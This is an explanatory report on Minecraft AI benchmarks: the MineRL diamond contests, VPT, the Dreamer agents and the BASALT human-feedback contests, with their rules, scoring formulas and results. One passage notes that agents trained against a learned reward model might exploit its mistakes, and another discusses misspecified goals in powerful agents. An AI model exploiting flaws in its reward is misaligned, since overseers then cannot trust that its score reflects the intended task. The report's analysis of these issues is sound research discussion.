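| Extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations | Extra reward for approaching tree-like objects |
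| A learned controller that chooses between sub-policies | A controller that switches when the agent holds a certain item |
| Combining the last few screen images | Applying a hand-written edge detector to the image |
| Public models pretrained on other data | Models pretrained on Minecraft data |

The 2020 rules banned even combined actions such as "walk forward for 2 seconds". The 2019 rules had been looser, and entrants had worked hard to reshape the list of actions using their own knowledge of the game. For 2020 the organisers also replaced the names of actions and inventory items with strings of numbers with no readable meaning, and changed the encoding between rounds. Finalists had to submit training code instead of a trained agent. The organisers deleted large files that might hide a pretrained model, then trained every entry from scratch in a version of the game with unfamiliar textures.

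### Three years of entries and scores

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| Best final score under the strict rules | 61.61 | 39.55 | 76.97 |
| Diamonds under the strict rules | None | None | None |
| Best score in the open track | No such track | No such track | 645.55 |

The rules were stricter and the training time shorter in 2020, so the lower score that year doesn't show that entrants got worse. It is also the runner-up's score, because the organisers later disqualified the original winner, which had scored over 70, for breaking the rules. Kanervisto and colleagues report that the 2021 winner beat the previous year's best by a large margin, which is true only if the disqualified entry doesn't count.

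That winner, a Tencent team called X3, trained a high-level controller to choose between sub-policies for different parts of the task. The runner-up, WinOrGoHome, scored 22.97 by imitating the recordings without any practice in the game. A team from the University of Geneva came third with GPT-2, a language model it retrained to predict players' actions. GPT-2 learned faster than a similar network that had not been trained on text.

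In 2021 the organisers added an open track, which allowed almost any method and any amount of computing. Its entrants found the contest's first diamonds. WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 under the strict rules and 645.55 in the open track, where it found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The team designed 20 actions by hand, wrote a more detailed reward function, and trained on 2.5 billion frames of play, more than 300 times the strict cap. X3 came second by scripting everything except tree-chopping, and found a diamond in 10% of its runs.

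Kanervisto and colleagues blame the lack of diamonds under the strict rules partly on the caps and partly on how rare the important events are. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must place a crafting table, face it and choose one particular action. It needs to do this only once per episode, so an algorithm has few chances to learn that the action matters.

### What the formula made easy and what it cost

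A program can check whether an agent holds a diamond, so the organisers could score hundreds of submissions without judges. During the first round in 2020, teams could submit an agent up to twice a week and see its score. Because the task stayed the same, Kanervisto and colleagues could rank the 2020 finalists against those of 2021. They also measured how often each agent obtained each item. The strict-track agents' success rates dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while the open-track winner's did not, which helped the organisers locate the problem.

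The score counted items, but the organisers wanted general learning methods that need little practice, so the rules had to close that gap. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports many questions about what the rules allowed, spread over several channels with no single complete answer. A committee also spent more hours than expected reading code to find hand-written behaviour. The caps on steps and training time caused no such trouble because they were numerical. In effect, the contest still relied on people to judge the methods, though not the agents' behaviour.

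Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that the rules had also limited active participation to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning, so they added the open track. But dropping the restrictions altogether would bring back the problems that *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) finds in most contests of this kind, where winners use game-specific tricks or more computing power, and others can't always reproduce the results.

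### Video PreTraining

OpenAI co-organised the 2020 contest and used MineRL heavily in its own research. In 2022 its researchers obtained diamonds with far more data and practice than the contest allowed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted to learn from the many Minecraft videos on the web, which show what players see but not which keys they press. Their method has four steps:

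1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.
2. A model learned from these recordings to infer an action from the images before and after it. It got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and a second model learned by behavioural cloning to copy them.
4. After further cloning on videos of the early game, reinforcement learning improved the second model, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

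The final agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same objective found diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%. The agent used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, as people do, which made the task much harder than in the contest. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues cite two earlier projects whose agents found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, both with simplified actions.

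Step 4 used about 14 billion frames of play, 1,750 times the contest's cap, and step 3 took 720 GPUs about nine days. The human data was still essential. When Baker and colleagues gave the same rewards to an agent that had never seen human play, it earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. So a correct reward function was not enough to teach the task, even with extensive practice. VPT later served as the baseline for the 2022 BASALT contest.

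### The Dreamer agents

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, used no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent learns a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises inside its predictions. The agent received rewards for the contest's 12 items and used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, 12.5 times the contest's cap, using one graphics processor for nine days.

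That result counts agents that found a diamond at some point in training, a much easier standard than VPT's success rate per episode. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long. They kept the contest's one-step crafting too.

Dreamer 4 used the ordinary mouse and keyboard and never played Minecraft before its test. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings from the VPT contractors. They used events logged in the recordings, such as picking up an item, to train a reward model. The agent then practised inside its world model for the predicted rewards. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts set which item to pursue next. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found a diamond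 in 0.7%.

VPT had reached a much higher rate, almost 20%, three years earlier, but it had practised in the game. The best version of VPT that learned only from recordings usually got no further than sticks, so Dreamer 4 was a clear advance on the problem it was built for. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, an MIT system that has since raised the success rate without practice in the game to 5.5%.

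### Why the diamond rates don't compare

| System | Learned from | Reward in training | Actions and game | Test episode | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, open track (2021) | 2.5 billion frames of play | Hand-written | 20 hand-designed actions | 15 minutes | 21% of episodes |
| VPT (2022) | Web video, contractor recordings, 14 billion frames of play | One per item | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | Almost 20% of episodes |
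| DreamerV3 (2023) | 100 million steps of play | One per item | One-step crafting, faster mining | 30 minutes | Every trained agent, at least once |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Contractor recordings | Learned from logged events | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 0.7% of episodes |
| Mirror (2026) | Contractor recordings, pretrained video model | None | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 5.5% of episodes |

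Someone who read only the last column would rank WinOrGoHome's agent above VPT, although VPT had less time and a much harder set of actions. Ryu and colleagues note that DreamerV3's episodes end when the agent first dies, while an agent in the hour-long tests comes back to life and carries on. Voyager, which Hafner and colleagues mention, differs even more. It gets about as far along the item chain as DreamerV3, but it uses a language model to call ready-made commands from a Minecraft scripting tool, so it never has to learn how to move or mine.

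*EviCraft* (2026) tests the same language-model agents under two sets of conditions, G and the easier L. Agents built on "Flash" models, such as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, reached a diamond in 32–40% of runs under G and 76–94% under L. The difficulty under G is finding resources hidden underground, since the agents made an iron pickaxe in 82–92% of runs but then often failed to find a diamond. Doubling the time limit under G helped less than switching to L, raising DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's diamond rate from 32% to 46%.

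### Contest entrants and large laboratories

Large laboratories produced most of the progress on diamonds. VPT came from OpenAI and both Dreamer agents came from Google DeepMind, while no contest entrant found a diamond under the strict rules. Even in the contest, the entrants who did best in 2021 worked for Tencent and the games company NetEase. Money was only part of the reason, since DreamerV3 needed a single modern graphics processor, which many university groups could afford. But its developers had already improved its learning algorithm over two earlier versions.

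The contest did give the laboratories useful tools. Hafner and colleagues built their Minecraft experiments on the MineRL environments, and Brandon Houghton, who co-created the MineRL dataset, helped develop VPT. The entrants' methods appear to have had less influence. Six of the top nine teams in 2019 divided the task among a hierarchy of policies, but VPT and DreamerV3 each trained a single policy for the whole chain of items.

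Neither system shows whether demonstrations could make 8 million steps of practice enough, which was the contest's original question. VPT had plenty of human data but trained for billions of steps. DreamerV3 used no human data, and Ryu and colleagues report that after 10 million steps, slightly more than the contest allowed, it was making an iron pickaxe in only 1.7% of episodes.

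## The BASALT competition: tasks without a reward function

In July 2021, several of the diamond contest's organisers helped launch a second Minecraft contest, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT. The diamond contest supplied demonstrations so that agents with a known reward function would need less practice, whereas BASALT replaces the reward function with demonstrations and other human feedback.

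Rohin Shah led the project. He had done his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley, and then moved to DeepMind. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists seven CHAI members on the team, including Stuart Russell, who warns in his book *Human Compatible* about AI systems that treat a flawed statement of their goal as certain. The other organisers came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest.

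Shah's motive was frustration at the lack of good benchmarks for learning from people's preferences. In a 2022 interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Shah said that researchers tended to make up a new environment for each method, so nobody could compare the methods fairly.

### What the organisers hoped to achieve

The proposal treats a reward function as only evidence of what its designers want. Shah explained on TalkRL that people who give feedback instead of writing a reward function only have to answer smaller questions, such as which of two clips is better or what the agent should have done at a given moment. The agent must still work out how to behave in situations the feedback doesn't cover, so part of the difficulty moves from the designer to the learning algorithm.

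Shah and colleagues expect better algorithms of this kind to help with "fuzzy" tasks, where any formula is at best a rough proxy for the goal. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, not realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out and ask for confirmation, or perhaps refuse. People can recognise situations in which an assistant should hesitate, even though nobody could list them all in advance.

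They also hope to make AI easier to govern. Legislators can't simply require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define those terms precisely enough. But they could require companies to train their systems to match what a "reasonable person" would call fair. For example, a law might require companies to train recommender systems to promote content that people predict would improve users' wellbeing.

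In the interview, Shah was less sure that this was feasible yet. Using GPT-3, a large language model of the time, to rank social media posts might take ten million times as much computation as an ordinary ranking system. But Shah thought that regulators often fail to act because they have no alternative to propose, and that a demonstration at reasonable cost would give them one. The proposal does not define who counts as a reasonable person, and much of the political disagreement would be about that.

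Their last reason is value alignment. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified goal could cause an existential catastrophe, and that it would be safer to build agents that learn people's goals from feedback. BASALT bears on this only indirectly, because its judges see finished agents attempting harmless tasks and the contest doesn't test whether an agent would accept correction after training. In the online discussion of the launch, Shah said the contest would likely help get AI systems to do what their designers intend, without solving the problem.

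### The four tasks

Each task has a short description in English. The agent sees a small image and a list of the items it carries. It ends the episode by throwing a snowball, so it must recognise when it has finished.

**FindCave.** The agent starts on a plain with only a snowball and must find a cave and throw the snowball after entering it, according to *General Information* in the documentation for MineRL, the contest's software. A program with access to the game's map could probably check whether the agent had done this, but one given only the image would need to recognise a cave in any light and from any angle.

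In AIcrowd's description of *MakeWaterfall*, the agent starts in the mountains with two water buckets, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. (MineRL's documentation lists only one bucket, which is enough for a large waterfall.) The agent must build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint, point the camera and throw the snowball, which counts as taking a photograph. Judges consider whether the agent made a waterfall and how attractive the picture is. Shah told TalkRL that writing a program to detect a waterfall in a rectangle of pixels sounded "really difficult". Even a program with access to the whole game world would have no formula for how scenic a view is.

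**CreateVillageAnimalPen.** AIcrowd's rules require the agent to build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of one kind into it, choosing from chickens, cows, pigs or sheep. The agent has 64 fence posts, 64 gates, and carrots, seeds and wheat to lure the animals. A program that can read the game's state can easily count animals inside a fence, but the agent must also not harm the village. AIcrowd's examples of harm are taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The agent may reshape the ground near a house to make room, so digging up a block is only sometimes harm.

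In AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* task, the agent must build a house in the style of the surrounding village, in an appropriate place such as beside the main path, without harming the village. The type of village varies. A program could compare the house with the game's own blueprints, but it would penalise a new design that a person would think fitted in. At the end, the agent gives a tour, turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof, because judges see only what the agent's camera shows and could otherwise pass a house with a missing wall.

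An English description can have loopholes too. The 2022 MineRL documentation added that the agent may not dig down from the surface to find a cave, which the 2021 wording would have allowed. It also requires the pen to have a gate that lets players in and out easily, and allows the agent to kill animals of the wrong kind that wander in. Human judges could have handled these cases without a written rule, but they might have disagreed about whether a cave the agent dug its way into should count.

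### From task description to score

The procedure in 2021 went like this:

1. The organisers published the descriptions and a Minecraft environment for each task, with no reward function.
2. Teams trained a separate agent for each task and submitted the agents with their training code.
3. The organisers ran the agents in newly generated worlds and recorded videos.
4. Raters who had read the same description watched two agents attempt the task in the same world and picked the better one.
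5. TrueSkill converted these comparisons into a rating for each agent on each task, and the organisers averaged a team's adjusted ratings over the four tasks.
6. The organisers read the training code of the top entries and retrained their agents.

On the contest's main page, AIcrowd offered 40 to 80 human demonstrations of each task, but teams could collect other feedback instead. The organisers also supplied a behavioural-cloning agent that took a couple of hours to train on one GPU. Copying alone is a weak method for MakeWaterfall because people spend most of a demonstration walking around the mountains and only a moment pouring the water. The agent therefore learned to approach waterfalls but typically didn't create them. It also had no memory, so it would have had trouble telling its own waterfall from a natural one. AIcrowd suggested having people watch the agent's attempts and mark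 the moments when it should have poured the water.

Teams could use almost any method, including a hand-written reward function or a fully scripted agent. The main ban was on extracting information from the Minecraft simulator that the environment didn't supply, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the type of every surrounding block. The ban applied during both training and the final test. The organisers imposed it because a robot in the real world can't look up such facts.

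For quick experiments, teams could simulate human comparisons in the older MineRL tasks that do have a reward function. If R(τ) is the total reward in a recording τ, the proposal's simulated person prefers recording 1 to recording 2 with probability

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βR in place of log-strength. The simulated person almost always picks the recording with more reward when β is large, and picks at random when β is zero.

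Training for all four tasks could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback in total. The organisers set these limits so that they could afford the retraining, to keep the contest open to small teams, and to encourage methods that use people's time well. Any program that asked for live feedback also needed an interface that a fluent English speaker could use after reading at most ten pages of instructions, so that the organisers could hire contractors to repeat a team's feedback as well as its computation. The organisers used the retraining only to catch cheating, and chose the winners by the ratings of the submitted agents.

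Human judging cost about $100 per submission, so the organisers planned two rounds. In the public round, visitors and rival teams compared videos on the website, with a $500 lottery as an incentive. Paid contractors then judged the 50 best agents, and the rules barred participants from judging in this round because they might sabotage one another. Contractors were to see examples of good and bad attempts first, and to answer extra questions about specific features of each attempt so that teams could learn why an agent had scored badly.

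Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report one change to the scoring plan. If all agents perform about equally on a task, rescaling their ratings to a standard deviation of 1 turns tiny differences into large ones. The organisers therefore converted a rating x to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the teams' ratings on that task. Suppose σ is 0.1 and an agent is 0.2 above the mean. The original plan would have given it a score of 2, and the revised formula gives it 0.2. As a result, a task on which every agent fails in much the same way hardly affects the final ranking.

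### Testing the case against Atari and MuJoCo

Shah gave seven reasons to prefer BASALT to the older benchmarks and thought many of them came down to realism. The more a test resembles the situation of someone who wants an agent to do a new job, the fewer chances there are for Goodhart's law to apply.

The most important reason is that Minecraft allows many goals, while an Atari game may have only one sensible thing to do. This argument holds up well, since the Hopper robot earns points for staying upright, but staying alive in Minecraft doesn't produce a waterfall. The starting items do hint at the task, and 64 fence posts and animal food are a fairly strong hint. FindCave is probably the easiest of the four tasks to make progress on without knowing the goal, because an agent that only seeks out new sights, like the curious agents that did well on Atari, should come across caves. It would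 still have no reason to stop there and throw the snowball.

One commenter on Shah's post proposed changing the old games instead, for example by removing death from Pong and asking the agent to lose, or by forbidding it to break certain bricks in Breakout. Shah agreed that this could easily improve on Atari and MuJoCo, but expected the result to be unrealistic in some other way. The idea deserves more credit, because an altered game would fix the worst problem and keep the cheap, exact scoring that BASALT gives up.

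Shah also argued that human judges are better evaluators than the "true" reward function, since a person asked whether a robot is moving quickly would give a very low score to one that stands still. He is right about Hopper, although a researcher could also catch that failure by comparing the robot's score with that of an agent trained on a constant reward. Human judges are harder to replace on MakeWaterfall, which has no reward function to correct.

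Shah, Wang and colleagues received hardly any of the questions about rules that had burdened the diamond contest, because BASALT's rules were open and any way of solving a task counted as progress. The organisers still had to read code to enforce the ban on simulator data. When a reader asked whether a team could train a tree detector on images generated by the Minecraft engine and build it into an agent, Shah said no. Shah admitted that a determined cheat could tune an agent's settings with forbidden data, copy the settings into the training code and avoid detection, but thought this was too much work to be worth it.

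Without a reward function, researchers can't tune an agent's settings on a hidden score. This removes a source of inflated results, but also a useful tool. Shah, Wang and colleagues suspect that BASALT attracted fewer entries than the diamond contest partly because it was hard to tell whether a change had helped. Anyone training an agent for a new real-world job would have the same difficulty, so the contest was realistic in this respect.

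Orsini and colleagues had found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. Shah pointed out that BASALT mostly avoids this problem because no trained agent can do the tasks well enough to supply demonstrations. That is true of demonstrations, but teams could still automate other kinds of feedback. One prize-winning team, short of time, generated its comparisons with fixed rules, such as always preferring a human clip to an agent's.

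Minecraft's popularity makes it easy to hire expert players, which should make it possible to use algorithms that rely on experts' time. The 2021 contest hardly tested this, since none of the top teams used live human feedback. The set-up may have discouraged some kinds of live feedback, as AIcrowd warned that contractors would give it over a remote connection and might struggle to play Minecraft well.

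Popularity also means plenty of video on the web. Shah sketched how someone might use it:

1. Train a model on YouTube videos and their captions to predict the next frame.
2. Train an agent to take actions that produce the predicted frames.
3. Write a caption for each BASALT task that leads the agent to do it.

OpenAI's VPT showed in 2022 that agents can learn a great deal from Minecraft videos, though it inferred the players' key presses instead of using captions. This was a good argument for using Minecraft, but it has little to do with human judging, because VPT's headline result was an agent that could craft diamond tools, which a program can check for.

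The last reason was that the tasks could become more ambitious over time. The organisers imagined agents eventually following arbitrary instructions on public servers while respecting other players' customs. MineRL's documentation for 2022 lists the same four tasks as the year before, but AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* describes a simulator that was harder to use because agents had to craft items through the ordinary menus. Even the easiest task had been hard for the 2021 entrants, so there was little reason to make the tasks harder yet.

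### Would hand-written rules be enough?

Some readers of the launch announcement doubted that the contest would test learning. One thought the contest would have been more interesting if the agent's designers did not know the task in advance, so the agent had to learn everything from demonstrations or a description. The reader could imagine solving MakeWaterfall without any machine learning, although it would take a massive amount of work, and worried that such solutions would not carry over to more complex tasks. The reader said the loose rules would matter less if the task were to follow arbitrary instructions.

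Shah replied that people who build AI systems for real use do know the task, so banning methods that rely on this knowledge would make the contest less realistic. Shah also saw allowing participants to write reward functions as a test of the common AI safety claim that reward functions are hard to write. If the claim is true, researchers should be able to find tasks where permission to write a reward function doesn't help. The organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks because hand-written methods looked too promising. Shah was less confident about scripts than about reward functions, and described the prediction that scripts would not be enough without a lot of effort as "sticking our necks out".

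The winning team, KAIROS, scripted many of its agents' actions, but it learned navigation from the demonstrations and trained a network to recognise what was on the screen. It finished narrowly ahead of a team that relied on imitation learning. Scripts were clearly useful, but they were not enough on their own. Shah told TalkRL that this was a benefit of the design, because the contest could show how much hand-written knowledge helps someone who simply wants good performance. That is a reasonable defence of BASALT as a test of how well agents perform tasks, but a weaker one of BASALT as a way to promote learning from human feedback, since a team can win while putting much of its effort elsewhere.

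Another reader objected that writing a reward function for one task is a different problem from writing one for a very general AI system. Shah was willing to defend the claim for individual tasks, and added that if task-specific systems could do everything people need and only very general ones were dangerous, the right policy would be to avoid building general ones. Others replied that commercial pressure favours general systems, and that even answering an Amazon customer's question properly can require broad abilities. BASALT can provide evidence about how hard it is to specify a task such as making a waterfall, but a separate argument is needed to show that this predicts how hard it is to specify the goals of a powerful AI system.

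### Why the organisers avoided automatic scoring

A commenter on Shah's newsletter suggested breaking the tasks into parts, so that a program could check whether the agent had found water, for instance, and people would judge only the waterfall's beauty. Shah replied that this was possible in Minecraft but would defeat the purpose, because anyone with an automatic evaluator can turn it into a reward function.

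An automatic evaluator can be turned into a reward function. Suppose a program E scores the recording of an episode. An entrant can define a reward that is zero until the final step, when it equals E(recording). An agent that maximises this reward also maximises the score. So if designers can't write a good reward function for a task, they can't write a good automatic evaluator for it either.

The argument assumes that entrants can run E. The organisers could have written an evaluator that reads the simulator's internal state, and then banned entrants from using that state. Christiano and colleagues used the hidden Atari score this way. Shah conceded the point, and said the organisers had considered it but had not come up with tasks they liked as much. A hidden evaluator would have made judging free and repeatable, but it would have limited BASALT to goals that a program can check.

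The argument also covers only evaluators that someone can write by hand. A reward model trained on human comparisons is a program too, and Shah agreed on TalkRL that machine learning can learn the concept of a waterfall even though nobody knows how to code it. Such a model could score BASALT agents automatically. But if entrants could train against it, they would have a reward function again, and their agents might learn to exploit its mistakes.

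### Replicable and reproducible scores

Shah and colleagues call an evaluation replicable if someone can rerun it and get exactly the same scores, and reproducible if a rerun gives similar and consistent results. A program that scores a fixed recording is replicable. BASALT's videos are replicable to the extent that teams' training procedures are, but its scores are not, because different people may judge the same pair of videos differently. The organisers claim only that the scores should be reproducible.

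Shah, Wang and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking settled, and TrueSkill's uncertainty for a typical agent was then about 0.7 points. The uncertainty in the gap between two such agents is about 0.7 × √2, or 1 point, so a lead of less than 2 points on a single task could easily be chance. The researchers thought it plausible that a second round of judging would reorder the top three teams, but they saw a large gap between those three and the rest. The public round had too few judgments, and its leaderboard had ranked the teams completely differently.

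More comparisons reduce random disagreement, but not a bias that most raters share. Shah and colleagues accept such bias within the contest, but add that anyone who applies the method elsewhere would need to check that the raters' judgments track real-world value. The 2021 procedure included no such check. On FindCave and much of the animal-pen task, the organisers could have compared the raters' choices with the simulator's record of where the agent and the animals ended up.

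## What the 2021 and 2022 BASALT competitions found

BASALT ran in 2021 and 2022 with the same four tasks. In both years the winning team combined hand-written scripts with machine learning. In 2022 the organisers recorded two expert human players attempting the tasks, and the judges rated both players well above every agent.

### The 2021 ranking

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021, and eight contractors judged thousands of pairs of videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that 80% of comparisons were draws.

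The table shows the top four teams, the organisers' behavioural-cloning baseline and the last-placed team. The final column averages the three tasks other than MakeWaterfall and is not part of the official results.

| Team | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse | Average | Average without MakeWaterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
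| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| PA-P | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 | −0.49 | −0.40 |

Each task score is an agent's TrueSkill rating, rescaled with the formula Shah and colleagues adopted, (x − μ) / max(σ, 1), where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the competitors' ratings on that task. An average agent scores zero, and the divisor is never less than 1. On BuildVillageHouse, scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18 and σ was about 0.09, while TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single agent was about 0.7. Dividing by 0.09 would have given mina about 2 points for a lead that could easily be chance.

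The organisers also wanted this rescaling to stop any one task from driving the result, but KAIROS won because of its score on MakeWaterfall. Its average over the four tasks is (−0.23 + 2.81 + 0.15 − 0.06) / 4 = 0.67. Without the 2.81 for MakeWaterfall, the average is −0.05, which drops KAIROS from first to fourth and makes obsidian the winner. Among the 11 competitors, including the baseline, KAIROS came seventh on FindCave and close to last on BuildVillageHouse, while obsidian came first or second on every task.

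Without the floor on σ, obsidian would have won with an average of about 1.3, and KAIROS would have come fourth with about 0.5. The floor barely affected KAIROS's big lead on MakeWaterfall, where ratings were widely spread, but it shrank the gaps on the other three tasks. Shrinking the gaps was clearly right for the house task. It is harder to say for FindCave and the animal pen, where σ was about 0.5 and 0.7, similar to TrueSkill's uncertainty about one agent.

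Shah and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three teams did well on a different task, because this suggests that the tasks test different abilities. It also means that the order of the three depends on how much weight one excellent result should get relative to several good ones.

### How the top teams of 2021 built their agents

KAIROS first tried to learn whole tasks from the demonstrations, using behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation. Neither worked well with so little data and computing time. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describe the mixture that the team used instead:

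1. People labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations with features such as the inside of a cave, the top of a mountain or animals in view.
2. A network learned to recognise these features on the screen.
3. A second network learned from the demonstrations how people walk around, ignoring every action except movement.
4. A program tracked the agent's position by adding up its movement commands, because the rules forbade reading the position from the simulator. The estimate drifted whenever an obstacle blocked the agent.
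5. A hand-written controller used the recognised features and the estimated position to decide which stage of the task came next. Scripts carried out the harder stages, for example by replaying the actions of human demonstrators to build a pen.

On MakeWaterfall, the agent climbed the mountain with its learned walking network. Scripts then poured the water, moved the agent to a viewpoint and threw the snowball. Unlike the baseline, a script needs no examples of pouring, which probably explains much of KAIROS's score of 2.81.

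The team also tested how much each part of its agent contributed. Seven people compared 268 pairs of videos. The TrueSkill ratings for who did the task best were 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 for a version that explored at random instead of using the learned walking network, 20.3 for a behavioural-cloning agent, and 32.6 for human players from the demonstration data. The first two ratings differ by 1.3, with an uncertainty of about 2 in the difference, so the test doesn't establish that learning to walk from demonstrations helped. Both versions used the network trained on people's labels, so the test doesn't measure how much the labels contributed either.

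On MakeWaterfall, Goecks and colleagues report that their agent outscored the human players, 26.5 to 24.4, but the gap is about as large as its uncertainty. The human recordings came from players of varying skill, who took longer than the agent partly because they searched for the best spot.

The only human data that the runner-up, obsidian, used was the demonstrations. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, trains a network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. These estimates provide both a reward function that would explain the demonstrators' choices and a way of acting on it. Unlike adversarial imitation, IQ-Learn needs only one training loop. The agent also practised in Minecraft during training and learned from that experience.

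obsidian's agent also had a memory, which the baseline lacked. After pouring its waterfall it stayed nearby and ended the episode, where agents without memory tended to wander off. The team removed the moments when demonstrators did nothing, and let the agent end an episode only when it was confident enough. Otherwise it used the same method on all four tasks with small adjustments. This is close to the general approach that the organisers hoped to encourage.

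NotYourRL set out to train a reward model on pairwise comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done on Atari. The team ran short of time and wrote three rules to make the comparisons:

- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats one from a random player.
- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

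The 80% figure is weak evidence that the model learned the task, because the rules label a clip by who made it and when. A model can predict those labels by recognising human play or the late stage of an episode, without learning what a waterfall is. NotYourRL similarly explained that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but may have carried too little information about the task. The team expected real human comparisons to work better but did not test this.

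None of the top teams used the live human feedback that the contest allowed. KAIROS collected its labels beforehand, obsidian used only recordings, and NotYourRL replaced its judges with rules. So the first BASALT contest mostly tested imitation and image labelling, and it provided little evidence about comparisons or corrections from people who watch an agent as it learns.

Teams also had no reliable way to check whether a change to their agent had helped, even in the last weeks, because the public leaderboard did not predict the final ranking. This probably kept nobody out of the final, because there were only ten complete entries and the organisers had planned to judge 50 agents.

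### New judges and human players in 2022

The second contest focused on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a new purpose. The organisers gave entrants VPT, OpenAI's model trained on Minecraft videos, and more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned on those demonstrations with behavioural cloning.

The organisers replaced the contractors with 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker needed more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate above 99%, and had to pass a Minecraft quiz. Workers also had to justify each choice in writing. The organisers read the justifications and threw out 417 answers, about 12%, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. Milani and colleagues later released the remaining 3,049 answers as part of the *BEDD* dataset. No worker supplied more than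 about a tenth of these answers.

The 2022 leaderboard includes the two expert players, who attempted the tasks in the same worlds as the agents, and an agent that acts at random:

| Competitor | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
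| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp finished 1.05 points above the baseline and 1.44 below the weaker human player. AIcrowd had advertised a $100,000 award if judges preferred an agent to human demonstrations at least half the time on three of the four tasks. Every agent was rated below both human players on every task, so no team was close to winning the award.

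Judges called far fewer draws in 2022 than in 2021: 28% on FindCave, 31% on MakeWaterfall and 44% on each of the two building tasks. A draw suggests that two agents are close but doesn't show which is better. If 80% of 1,000 comparisons are draws, judges have chosen a winner in only 200.

Milani and colleagues suggest that the drop in draws supports their new way of judging, though they concede that it may come from the change of workers. Better agents are another possible cause. All of the 2022 agents could at least walk around the world, and judges called the most draws on the building tasks, where most agents still achieved little. The 2021 leaderboard had no human players or random agents, and adding them must also have reduced draws, since judges can easily choose between the two. The data can't separate these causes, so the lower draw rate is weak evidence about the quality of the judging.

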